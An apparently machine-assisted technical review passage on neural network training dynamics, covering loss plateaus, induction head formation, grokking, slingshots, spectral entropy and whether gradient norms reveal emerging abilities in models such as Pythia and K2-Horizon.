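$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

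Since they start equal, they stay equal. The product $p = ab$ and the gradient norm are therefore

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+9{,}999\,e^{-2t}}, \qquad \|\nabla L\| = \sqrt{2p}\,(1-p)$$

| Time | Product $ab$ | Loss | Gradient norm |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.104 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.462 | 0.268 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.297 | 0.522 |
| 4.26 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.544 |
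| 4.61 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.688 | 0.049 | 0.366 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 0.002 | 0.079 |

By time 3 the loss has fallen by less than 8 per cent, and by time 6 it is almost zero. With a learning rate of 0.001, the plateau lasts 3,000 steps and nearly all the learning happens in the next 3,000.

The plateau occurs because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. The error is largest at the start, but both weights are tiny, so both gradients are too. As the weights grow, they increase each other's gradients, until the shrinking error reduces the gradients faster than the growing weights increase them. The gradient norm is proportional to $\sqrt p\,(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 1/3$. It reaches this peak, 38 times its initial value, at time 4.26, before the network gets halfway to its target at time 4.61.

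Starting both weights at a smaller value, 0.001, delays everything by 2.3 time units, but the gradient norm still peaks at the same height and at the same product of the weights.

A network with a single weight $w$ that starts at 0.0001 computes the same function at the start as the two-weight network, and it learns the same function in the end. But its gradient norm is $1-w$, which is highest at the first step and falls from then on. There is no plateau, and $w$ reaches one half at time 0.69. The plateau and the peak in the two-weight network came from writing one number as a product of two, so a gradient peak does not show what a network has learned, or even that it has learned anything complicated.

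Under gradient flow, the weights move at a speed equal to the gradient norm. The norm of the weights is $\sqrt{2p}$, so their speed relative to that norm is $1-p$. This relative speed is close to 1 throughout the plateau and has already fallen to 0.67 when the gradient norm peaks. An optimiser that moved each weight by the same amount at every step, as Adam roughly does, would still produce a gradient peak at $p = 1/3$, but the parameter velocity would be constant.

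Products of weights occur in every network with more than one layer. In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study networks that multiply each input feature by its own chain of weights and add up the results. With chains of three weights, the time a feature needs to grow is inversely proportional to the size of the starting weights, but the time needed to fit it afterward doesn't depend on that size. In the example above, adding a third weight that also starts at 0.01 delays the gradient peak from time 4.3 to about 99. At that peak, the product of the three weights is two fifths.

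Zhao and colleagues describe the wait before a feature grows as a distance divided by a speed. The starting weights set the distance, and the correlation between the feature and the target sets the speed. The feature with the shortest wait grows first. Others may follow one at a time, so the loss can plateau and drop several times if a network has several useful features. The proofs apply to gradient flow without noise, in the limit as the starting weights approach zero.

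### Progress during a plateau

Transformers have plateaus too, and Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied what changes inside small ones before the loss drops. In their main task, a moving sum, the network reads 16 numbers and must output the first number, followed by the sum of each adjacent pair in order, with every result replaced by its remainder after division by 17. For an input that begins 5, 9, 14, the correct output begins 5, 14, 6.

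The network had one attention layer with one head. It was trained with Adam at a constant learning rate of 0.0001, without weight decay, on new examples at every step. The drop therefore can't come from a learning-rate schedule, weight decay or memorised examples.

During the plateau, the network had already learned to copy the first number, the easy part of the task, but elsewhere it mostly repeated itself. Within about 50 steps, roughly 80 per cent of its outputs matched the next one. Its internal representations of the different output positions had also become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither pattern was present in the untrained network.

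The attention pattern improved more gradually than the loss. To produce each output correctly, the head has to attend to the one or two inputs that determine it. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention on those inputs, which rose from near zero to about 0.8 over the run. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss hardly changed, but this share rose noticeably, and the repetition and the similarity between representations both fell.

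The evidence so far is a correlation in time. To test whether attention was slowing learning, the researchers multiplied the attention on the correct inputs by a constant during training. A factor of 10 from the start shortened the plateau and limited the peak similarity between representations to about 0.6. Factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened the plateau. Starting the stronger attention at step 25, 50 or 75 also helped, and the similarity dropped immediately.

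Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, in which the attention values do not have to add up to 1, so multiplying some of them by 10 redirects attention but also makes the layer's output larger and changes the gradients that pass through it. A second test avoids this problem. They took the attention weights and embeddings from a fully trained network, fixed them, and trained the remaining layers from random values. The plateau disappeared, but it remained when they instead fixed the trained feed-forward layer, or the trained embeddings and output layer.

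The comparison between these transplants is strong evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck in this task. It does not explain why attention is slow to learn, which Gopalani and Hu leave open. They also tried other tasks, and the loss had no noticeable plateau in one where the correct output is the first number repeated. Repetition is evidently easy for a transformer to learn, which may be why it appears first.

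They found the same early similarity between representations in public language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights, it started between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose above 0.9 within a few training steps. In OLMo 2 7B, it was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. These results are only observational, since nobody intervened on these models' attention.

### The parts of an induction head

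An induction head is an attention pattern that copies whatever followed the previous appearance of the current word. It needs two layers. A head in the first layer adds information to each word about the word before it. A head in the second layer uses this information to find the word that came after an earlier copy of the current one.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, reduced this to a problem they could nearly solve. The network sees $N$ item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to give that item's label. Items and labels are new random vectors in every example, so the network can't store the answers in its weights and has to find them in the input.

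Their simplified transformer has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of each vector. They proved that if all the weights start at zero and the gradients contain no noise, training changes only 19 independent quantities, however large $D$ is. When they then trained the network with ordinary stochastic gradients, three of the 19 ended up much larger than the rest:

- $\alpha_3$ makes each label attend to the item just before it, in the first layer.
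- $\beta_2$ makes the repeated item attend to the label that has picked up a matching item, in the second layer.
- $\gamma_3$ copies the label found by the second layer to the output.

The loss fell as these three quantities grew. To test whether this was more than a correlation, Muşat and colleagues trained the network again and allowed only the three to change. The curves were almost the same, and the head formed slightly earlier. The three quantities are therefore sufficient in this network, and the other 16 do not help them to form. In Honarvar's complementary experiment on a tiny copying transformer, blocking a few directions of movement prevented most of the learning.

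With only three quantities left, they could also work out the order of events. They count a quantity as having emerged when it first exceeds one half.

With 10 pairs, an untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly over the 21 positions, so the correct label has a weight of only 1/21 in its output. This average is still a slightly better guess than zero, so $\gamma_3$ grows first, in a time proportional to $N$. $\beta_2$ grows next. Its gradient is proportional to $1/N^2$ because it also depends on the item that each label has picked up in the first layer, which is diluted by another factor of about $N$. Once $\beta_2$ and $\gamma_3$ have grown, $\alpha_3$ has a strong gradient and grows quickly. The whole head therefore takes a time proportional to $N^2$ to form, so for long inputs, doubling the number of pairs makes learning take four times as long. Their experiments agreed with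 this.

Untrained attention still passes on a faint average of the right information, so the network, unlike the two-weight product, can learn even when it starts at exactly zero.

It also means that the size of the gradient can mislead about when useful learning happens. By these bounds, the gradient is of order $1/N$ while $\gamma_3$ is growing and falls to order $1/N^2$ afterwards. During the early period of larger gradients, the network learns to output an average of everything it has seen, which is of no use for finding a particular label, and the useful change comes much later.

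The exact times depend on assuming that all the vectors are at right angles to each other, that only three quantities can change, and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair. The architecture also keeps the outputs of different layers separate, whereas an ordinary transformer adds them together. Muşat and colleagues found the same structure in the weights of a standard two-layer transformer without feed-forward layers, so the head does not result from these simplifications, though the timing might.

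### Smeared keys

Another way to test such an explanation is to make one part of the mechanism easier to form and see whether the transition moves. Catherine Olsson and colleagues did this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They had noticed that induction heads formed at about the same time as small language models became sharply better at using earlier text, often with a visible bump in the loss curve. The timing suggested a connection but could not establish one.

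Olsson and colleagues modified attention so that each head could mix a word's key with the previous word's key, in a proportion that the head learned. They called this a smeared key. It gives a head information about the previous word directly, whereas an ordinary network needs a first layer to collect it.

If induction heads caused the improvement, the smeared key should make it come sooner in networks with two or more layers, and make it possible in networks with one layer, which ordinarily can't form an induction head. Both predictions came true. In the terms used by Muşat and colleagues, the smeared key removes one of the two factors of $N$ that hold back $\beta_2$.

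This is better evidence that induction heads cause the transition than the coincidence in time is, because the change targeted a specific step of the mechanism and moved the transition in the predicted direction. However, a smeared key would also help any other mechanisms that rely on the previous word, so the experiment does not rule out a contribution from them.

### Grokking

In the experiments described so far, the training loss and the test loss fall together. In grokking, the test loss falls much later than the training loss. The network fits its training examples early, gives wrong answers to new ones for a long time, and then learns to answer those correctly too.

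The usual tasks come from modular arithmetic, where a network learns to add or divide numbers and keep only the remainder. It is trained on some of the possible problems and tested on the rest. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97. It reached high accuracy on the training examples at around step 300, but its accuracy on the held-out examples began to improve only after 100,000 steps.

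Two weights and one training example are enough to reproduce this kind of delay. Suppose a network outputs $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$ and the correct rule is to output $x_2$, so the right weights are $(0, 1)$. The only training example has input $(1, 2)$ and target 2. Any weights with $a_1 + 2a_2 = 2$ fit it perfectly.

If the weights start at $(0, 0)$ and the learning rate is 0.1, the error halves at every step, and after 20 steps the weights are almost exactly $(0.4, 0.8)$. The network now fits the training example, but for a new input of $(1, 0)$ it outputs 0.4 instead of 0. Without regularisation, further training would leave the weights there.

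Adding a penalty of $0.00001$ times the sum of the absolute weights, known as the L1 norm, slowly pushes the network along the line of perfect fits towards the correct weights, $(0, 1)$, because the L1 norm is 1.2 at $(0.4, 0.8)$ and 1 at $(0, 1)$. The distance is 0.45 and each step covers about 0.00000045, so the network takes about a million steps to generalise, compared with 20 to fit its data.

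The speed along the line is the same for the entire million steps, so one can't use it to work out whether 900,000 steps remain or 100. One could work this out from the current L1 norm, but only if one already knew which norm to measure and what its final value would be. The improvement is also perfectly steady. It would look sudden on a plot with a logarithmic time axis, because half of it happens between step 500,000 and step 1,000,000, which take up only a small part of the axis.

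### Slingshots

Thilak and colleagues trained networks without weight decay, so no explicit penalty was acting on the weights. The norm of the last layer grew rapidly until the training loss spiked, then stopped growing for a while before the cycle began again. They called each cycle a slingshot. In these runs, generalisation almost always came at the start of a slingshot.

The last layer's weights grow because larger weights can keep lowering the loss even after the network classifies every training example correctly. If a network choosing between two answers gives the correct one a score 5 points higher, the usual classification loss is 0.0067. Doubling the last layer's weights raises the difference to 10 and lowers the loss to 0.000045 without changing the network's answer.

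The gradients shrink along with the loss, and under Adam small gradients can lead to instability. The curvature in the direction of the update peaked briefly at each slingshot. The internal representations hardly changed while the norm was growing and changed rapidly when the growth stopped. Thilak and colleagues suggest that the instability moves the weights into a new region, where the network finds features that generalise. They say they have no satisfactory theory for it.

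To test the connection between slingshots and grokking, they raised Adam's constant $\epsilon$. Larger values produced fewer slingshots and later grokking. At $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ there were no slingshots, and the network had still not generalised after 500,000 steps. However, this intervention does not affect slingshots alone. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, a weight with a steady gradient of $10^{-8}$ moves at only 0.1 per cent of Adam's usual speed, so it moves as far in 500,000 steps as it normally would in 500. The network may have failed to generalise because its weights were barely moving, whether or not it needed slingshots.

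Their own measurements fit this reading. In runs with a large $\epsilon$, the weights before the last layer stayed much closer to their starting direction.

Other runs showed that slingshots are neither sufficient nor necessary for generalisation. Some networks had slingshots but did not grok. With weight decay, the slingshots disappeared and the network generalised sooner. Restricting the lengths of the last layer's weights and inputs also allowed the network to generalise, and training was stable with the right settings. Slingshots may still help a network whose weights are not limited in another way.

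It is less clear whether weight decay also removes the instability. The paper's main text describes training with weight decay as stable, but the appendix reports that the loss and accuracy were still unstable.

### Hidden states of a training run

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained the same network 40 times with different random seeds to look for patterns that are less obvious than a cycle in one layer's norm, which is easy to see on a plot. At each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics of the weights, including their L1 and L2 norms (the L2 norm is the ordinary length), their mean and variance, and the spread of the singular values of each weight matrix.

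They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a training run is always in one of a few states that can't be observed directly, and that each state produces a typical range of statistics. The fitted model gives the states and the probabilities of moving between them, which together form a map of training.

For a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113, the map had several routes. The fastest runs went straight from state 1, where the network memorised its training examples, to state 3, where it generalised. Slower runs passed through one or two other states first. The L2 norm fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the fast route. In the first transition on the slower routes it fell by either 0.59 or 2.08, so the drop could be too small or too large. Hu and colleagues call an optional state a "detour" if runs that spend longer in it also take longer to generalise.

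The share of a run spent in each state accounted for nearly 98 per cent of the variance in time to generalisation ($R^2$ = 0.977). Part of this correlation is built in. If every run has 100 checkpoints, a run that generalises at checkpoint 60 must spend 60 of them in states that come before generalisation, while one that generalises at checkpoint 20 must spend only 20. Hu and colleagues note that the regression is not a forecast, because it uses data from the whole run.

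Their changes to the training set-up are more informative. They put back layer normalisation, which an earlier version of the network had left out, and reduced the batch size. The network then generalised about 30 times faster, the differences between seeds disappeared and the map became a single line. In the opposite experiment, they removed batch normalisation and residual connections from ResNet-18, whose 40 runs on CIFAR-100 had all followed the same route. The map then forked, and runs converged after an average of 3,530 steps on one branch and 7,260 on the other.

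So the long delay is not inherent to modular addition. But Hu and colleagues changed two settings at once, and it isn't entirely clear which two, because the text lists a smaller batch and a figure caption lists a lower learning rate. Layer normalisation also changes how the weight norm relates to the effective learning rate. Any of these could have changed how fast the weights turned, so the result doesn't confirm that the detour states caused the delay.

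### Weight norm as an explanation

An influential explanation of grokking is that memorising solutions have larger weights than generalising ones, so weight decay slowly moves the network from memorising to generalising. Weight decay does speed up grokking in many experiments, and the L2 norm of the weights often falls as the network generalises.

The two-weight example contradicts the general form of this explanation. The memorising weights $(0.4, 0.8)$ have an L2 norm of 0.89 and the correct weights $(0, 1)$ have a norm of 1, so the norm rises as the network generalises. Weight decay would hinder generalisation here, because the memorising weights are the shortest vector that fits the training example.

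Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, proved a general version. If a small penalty favours a property that the generalising solution has, the network first fits its data and then needs additional steps in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Halving either the learning rate or the penalty doubles the delay. The property can be a small L2 norm, but it can also be having few non-zero weights, which an L1 penalty encourages, or using few directions in a weight matrix. A penalty on the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, encourages the last of these.

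Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues tested the sparse case on the recovery of a vector with 100 entries, only five of them non-zero, from 30 measurements. With an L1 penalty, the network fitted the measurements and much later found the vector. With an L2 penalty, it could not find the vector. When the starting weights were large, the L2 penalty still produced a sudden drop in the test error as the norm shrank, but the network ended at a wrong answer. They call this "grokking without understanding", a phrase taken from earlier work. A sudden drop in the test error therefore need not mean that a network has found the rule.

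They also trained a small network on addition modulo 97, with 40 per cent of the sums as training data. All three penalties led to grokking, and weaker penalties delayed it. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm went up during training while the network generalised.

Intervening on the penalty shows that a falling L2 norm is not necessary for grokking. It may still explain grokking in runs that use weight decay, where the optimiser pushes the L2 norm down. Anyone who uses a norm to track the approach of generalisation has to choose one that matches the penalty.

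### Spectral entropy

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, propose to track the network's activations instead of its weights. They take the activations just before the output layer for many inputs and compute how their variance is distributed over different directions. If direction $k$ has a share $p_k$ of the variance, the normalised spectral entropy over $d$ directions is

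$$\tilde H = -\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d} p_k\log p_k}{\log d}$$

The entropy is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it all lies in one direction. With 128 directions, an even spread over only 19 of them gives about 0.61. Multiplying all the activations by 10 doesn't change the entropy, so it avoids some of the problems that the length of the weights causes for the gradient norm.

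In ten runs of a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, the weight norm grew first while the entropy stayed high. Then the norm levelled off and the entropy fell. In every run, the entropy dropped below a threshold of 0.609 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier. The threshold was 0.655 on a different task, combining permutations of five objects, so it has to be measured again for each task.

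The order of events is again only a correlation, so Truong and colleagues intervened by mixing the network's representations during training, which kept the entropy from collapsing. This delayed grokking by 5,020 steps, but the evidence was weak ($p = 0.044$). They then repeated the experiment while rescaling the weights so that their norm followed the same path as in a normal run. In the 28 of 30 runs that generalised, the delay was 8,304 steps, and the statistical evidence was strong. The weight norm alone can't explain this delay, because it was the same with and without mixing.

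It is less clear whether entropy explains the delay. Mixing representations interferes with what the network computes, and that could slow learning by itself, with the high entropy as a side effect. A fairer test would add a disturbance of similar strength that still let the entropy fall. Matching the norm also unexpectedly made the delay longer. If the norm had no influence, matching it should have made little difference, so the rescaling itself may have slowed training.

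Truong and colleagues do not claim to have fully established causation. In networks without attention, entropy collapsed but the networks did not generalise, so low entropy does not guarantee grokking, though it may be required for it in their transformer.

Their other argument for separating the two quantities is that weight norm and entropy are only weakly correlated (−0.248). But their confidence interval, −0.049 to 0.050, doesn't contain that estimate, so at least one of these numbers is wrong. Even a correctly reported weak correlation would not prove much. If the norm stops rising before the entropy starts to fall, the correlation can be low even if the rise leads to the fall.

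They also fitted a formula that predicts the remaining time until grokking from how far the entropy is above its threshold. On average, it forecasts grokking 12,370 steps ahead, with a mean error of 4.1 per cent. It can indicate that grokking is approaching in a familiar task, but it can't reliably predict when, because it accounts for only 54 per cent of the variance and its 95 per cent prediction interval is 6,000 steps either way, about half the average lead.

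Gopalani and Hu's results make it hard to treat concentrated representations as a general sign of learning. In their transformers, representations at different positions became nearly parallel early on, while the network was stuck on a plateau, and spread apart as it learned. Measuring how parallel representations are is different from measuring spectral entropy, which subtracts the average activation first and so ignores whatever all the representations share. Still, someone who expected representations to narrow as a network learns would have mistaken the plateau for learning.

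## Do training logs track what language models can do?

For the smallest networks, researchers can work out in advance which weights have to grow before the network solves its task. Nobody can do that for a language model. Suppose a model's gradient norm jumps at step 60,000, and soon afterwards the model can copy a long string of numbers. To conclude that the jump marks the formation of a copying mechanism, one has to accept four claims:

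1. The norm changed by more than it normally varies.
2. The learning-rate schedule, the data, gradient clipping and the weight norm do not explain the change.
3. A structure inside the network changed at the same time.
4. That structure produces the new ability.

If each of the argument's four claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be a 41 per cent chance that all four were true. The late rise of the gradient norm in Defazio's language model was large enough to count as a change, but correcting the weight decay removed most of the rise, so the second claim is false in this case.

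### A dip at one billion weights

In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) argues, partly from gradient norms, that language models go through a phase transition as they get larger. The main evidence is their scores on two benchmarks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick a sensible continuation of a short passage, and TruthfulQA tests whether it avoids common misconceptions. Across eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, the two scores had a correlation of −0.989, but in large models from several other families they rose together. Amin puts Pythia's transition at 3.5 billion weights, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 13.4 billion.

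The loss followed a single power law across all eight models and showed no transition, so Amin looked for confirmation in the gradients of six of them, the largest with 2.8 billion weights. The gradient norm was roughly proportional to the loss raised to the power 3.5, but the norm for the model with 1 billion weights was 37 per cent below this trend. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the norm was 89.4 for the smallest model, 20.2 at 1 billion weights and 21.7 at 2.8 billion. Amin interprets the low value at 1 billion weights as a slowdown at the transition and the higher value at 2.8 billion as a recovery.

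It is hard to tell whether these differences exceed normal variation. Amin reports no spread over batches or training seeds, and the "recovery" is a rise of only 7 per cent. The trend has two parameters fitted to only six models, which leaves little information about how far models usually fall from it. The dip is also at 1 billion weights, well outside the interval Amin gives for the transition.

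A bigger problem is that the models differ in architecture. Amin concedes that the dip is "partly architectural", because the 1-billion-weight model has 16 layers and its neighbours have 24. If every layer had the same gradient norm, that difference alone would multiply the global norm by $\sqrt{16/24}$, a drop of 18 per cent, and leave a further drop of 23 per cent to explain. The same rough estimate more than accounts for the recovery. Pythia's 2.8-billion-weight model has 32 layers, which would raise the norm by 41 per cent compared with 16 layers, far more than the observed 7 per cent. Larger Pythia models also had lower peak learning rates, which changes the length at which the weights settle.

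Amin replies that three other models near this size, OPT-1.3B, BLOOM-1.1B and OLMo-1B, show the transition despite their different architectures. In each, TruthfulQA scores improved by at most 0.09 points for every point gained on HellaSwag. But these are benchmark scores, so they cannot show that the gradient dip in Pythia has the same cause. In Amin's own table, the transition for the OPT family occurs at 0.12 billion weights, less than a tenth the size of OPT-1.3B.

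Amin also compared the average internal representations of 16 reasoning prompts and 16 truthfulness prompts. In the 1-billion-weight model, the output layer reduced their similarity from 0.725 to 0.639, whereas in models with 410 million and 2.8 billion weights it increased the similarity by about 0.15. The reduction could be a real bottleneck or another effect of the 1-billion-weight model's unusual shape, and nothing connects it to the gradient norm.

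Amin's evidence connecting the bottleneck with behaviour is weaker still. Adding a "truth direction" to the activations changed the output on 60 per cent of prompts in the model with 410 million weights, 30 per cent at 1 billion and 20 per cent at 2.8 billion. A changed output may still be wrong, although the abstract presents the 60 per cent figure as corrections of misaligned outputs. In one example, given a prompt that all birds can fly and that penguins are birds, the steered model went on to describe the Antarctic as a paradise for penguins.

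The dip is currently poor evidence of a phase transition. A fairer test would be to train several models with 1 billion weights each, some with 16 layers and some with 24, and measure their gradient norms on the same batches.

### Abilities that appear at random times

The evidence is much better for the other half of the argument, that a particular structure produces an ability. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten training seeds per size. For each prompt, they looked for the first saved checkpoint of each model whose most likely next token was correct. The tasks were to copy a string, finish a repeated word, continue a numbered list, and choose the right person in a sentence about John and Mary.

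Models of the same size learned to copy at very different times. Some small models never learned to, but all ten runs did at both 160 and 410 million weights. Larger models also learned earlier on average.

Runs of the same size follow the same learning-rate schedule, so the schedule alone can't determine when the ability appears. Baherwani and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the starting weights, but Pythia's extra seeds also change the order of the training data, so these results don't separate the two effects.

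They then tested what had changed inside the models. For each attention head, they took the attention pattern from the first checkpoint that could do the task and inserted it into the previous checkpoint, leaving everything else as it was. They ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of the correct token. Inserting the patterns of the top 16 heads together recovered most of the ability.

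In the copying task, two of these heads resembled the two parts of an induction head. The earlier checkpoint could already do most of what the task required once it attended to the right places. This result supports the claim that the attention patterns produce the ability more directly than a coincidence in timing does. It also agrees with the experiments on smaller networks, where making induction heads easier to form made the transition happen earlier.

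Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads for their effect on one prompt and then tested them on that same prompt, which makes the result look somewhat cleaner than it is. In the 410-million-weight models, the sets of top heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23 per cent on average, compared with about 5 per cent for randomly chosen sets. In one seed the overlap was only 7 per cent. The model may therefore use partly different heads for different prompts, even within one simple task.

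It is less certain how suddenly these abilities appear. Most of the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, which is about 2 billion tokens of training, so a change spread over several hundred steps would look instantaneous. Plotting the probability of the correct token also makes the change look more sudden. If the natural logarithm of this probability rises by 1 per checkpoint, from −7 to 0, the loss on that token falls at a constant rate, but the probability rises from 0.001 to 0.37 over the first six intervals and then to 1 in the last.

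Baherwani and colleagues report no gradient norms for these runs, so their experiment does not show whether anything in the logs changed when the attention patterns formed. The loss of a whole language model probably would not change noticeably when such patterns formed. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000 and raises the probability of the correct token from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. In the largest K2-Horizon model, the loss typically fluctuated by about 0.012 from step to step, more than 25 times as much.

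A jump is easier to see when the ability makes up a large part of the task. Baherwani and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on strings of 16 random bits. It had to output 16 new bits, each determined by whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss fell in clear steps as the network learned one output bit after another. During one step they examined, two attention heads switched from nearly uniform attention to the right inputs. Each output bit accounts for a sixteenth of the error on this task, so learning one visibly lowers the loss.

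As in Gopalani and Hu's experiments, the slowest part was learning where to attend. Biasing the network's attention towards the correct inputs removed the plateau almost entirely. In another task, the network had to update a row of cells using a rule that depended only on neighbouring cells. With 512 cells, it made no progress in 10,000 steps without the bias, but got past the plateau in about 100 steps with it.

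The Pythia runs learned the task at random times, which could help distinguish bumps in the gradient norm caused by the learning-rate schedule from those caused by the new attention patterns. Someone with the logs of all ten runs could plot the norms twice, aligned first by training step and then by the step at which each model learned the task. Bumps from the schedule should coincide in the first plot, and bumps from the attention patterns in the second.

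### Words in a small Shakespeare model

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for a transition that would not show up in the loss. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's writing, using five seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

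Between epochs 230 and 250, the average length of the model's correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different incorrect words peaked near epoch 250 and then fell sharply. "You" became common as the fragments "y" and "yo" disappeared. Neither the training loss nor the validation loss showed a visible transition.

Hong and Hong also divided the text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct words in each. If correct words occurred independently at a low rate, the counts would follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. They tracked the ratio

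$$D = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(N)}{\mathbb{E}[N]}$$

where $N$ is the number of correct words in a window. $D$ started near 1 and ended below 1, meaning that correct words had become more evenly spread than chance would predict. Some of this change is unavoidable. If each word were correct with probability $p$, independently of the others, $D$ would be $1-p$. It would fall from 0.95 to 0.2 as the share of correct words rose from 5 to 80 per cent, with no change in how the model arranges them.

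The measures were meant to answer an objection by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who argued that many abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, it gets ten in a row right with probability $p^{10}$. When $p$ rises from 0.8 to 0.95, $p^{10}$ rises from 0.11 to 0.60, so a gradual improvement looks like a jump.

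Hong and Hong argue that this objection doesn't apply because word length and the spread of correct words are continuous. But they generated the text by always choosing the most likely next character, which imposes a threshold. If the probability of "o" after "y" rises from 0.49 to 0.51 and overtakes another character, the character after every such "y" can change at once, even though the loss on the "o" falls by only 0.04. Sampling characters in proportion to their probabilities would remove this threshold and show whether the transition is still sharp.

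The timing is unclear too, because the paper uses "epoch" and "step" for the same numbers. If they are epochs, the model had trained on the 1.1 million characters more than 200 times before it could reliably produce "you", which is hard to believe. If they are steps, the transition came very early in training, when a warmup schedule could also matter.

Hong and Hong did not measure gradients or the network's internal structure, which they leave to future work. Their result is consistent with a change that does not appear in the loss, but it is not evidence about whether such a change would appear in the gradient norm.

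### Benchmark scores in K2-Horizon

A benchmark score can also change sharply without a visible change in the loss. *K2-Horizon* reports an example from the model with 3.7 billion weights, during the extra training on more carefully chosen data that followed its main run. After 20,000 steps of this phase, the model's score dropped by about 28 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. The loss did not spike at the same time. By the next evaluated checkpoint, both scores were higher than before the drop.

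MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a drop of 28 points cannot be chance. The 375-billion-weight model had smaller drops on a reasoning test and a programming test, also without a noticeable change in the loss.

The developers do not identify a cause. The model may have briefly lost some of its ability, or it may have started writing its answers in a form the scoring program could not read. The second explanation would fit the earlier trouble with K2-V2's GSM8K scores, and it would also explain the normal loss. If the scoring program looks for a particular token before the final answer, and the model's probability of writing that token falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the program will miss most of the answers, but the average loss over a 500-token solution will rise by only 0.004. Reading some of the answers, or measuring the probability the model gives to the correct ones, would distinguish between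 the two explanations.

Over longer periods, the loss and the test scores of the largest model moved at very different rates. Its extra training had four stages.

| End of stage | Training loss | Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Short programs (MBPP) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.65 | 70.7 | 81.3 | 95.7 | 85.8 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 78.0 | 89.2 | 95.5 | 92.0 |
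| 3 | 0.45 | 78.1 | 91.9 | 95.3 | 87.6 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 84.9 | 92.5 | 95.1 | 93.8 |

From stage 1 to stage 2, the loss fell by 0.19 and the science score rose by 7.3 points. From stage 3 to stage 4, the loss fell by only 0.04, but the science score rose by almost as much. The school mathematics score fell slightly throughout, and the programming score fell by 4.4 points in stage 3 even though the loss fell during that stage.

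The stages used different data and text lengths, so their losses aren't really comparable. The problem is clearer in the main run, where the data changed between the two phases. The loss averaged 0.88 at the end of the first phase and 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second. After 8 trillion more tokens it was 0.98, still higher than before the change, but this doesn't show that the extra training made the model worse. Evaluating every checkpoint on the same text would remove this problem, although it would not reveal a change in answer format.

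### Gradient rank and layer convergence

The gradient norm reduces millions of derivatives to one length. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, kept more of the information by measuring how many directions the gradient of a weight matrix uses. Any matrix stretches space by different amounts along different directions, and its singular values $\sigma_k$ are these amounts. Dividing each by their sum gives shares $p_k$, and the effective rank is

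$$\mathrm{ER} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr)$$

A matrix with four equal singular values has an effective rank of 4, and one with two equal singular values and two zeros has an effective rank of 2. Diehl Martinez and colleagues divided the effective rank by the width of the layer's intermediate representation to compare models of different sizes. Like spectral entropy, the result does not depend on the matrix's overall scale.

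They also measured how early each layer settled, by comparing its activations at each checkpoint with those at the end of training. For this they used centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A_t, A_T) = \frac{\|A_t^\top A_T\|_F^2}{\|A_t^\top A_t\|_F\,\|A_T^\top A_T\|_F}$$

$A_t$ and $A_T$ contain the activations at step $t$ and at the end of training, with their averages subtracted, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. A value of 1 means the two sets of activations match apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

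In Pythia, the activations of larger models settled earlier in training. After 20 per cent of training, the similarity to the final activations averaged 0.8 for the feed-forward layers and 0.7 for the attention layers of the 2.8-billion-weight model. The similarity was around 0.5 in the models with 70 and 160 million weights. Earlier layers settled before later ones at every model size.

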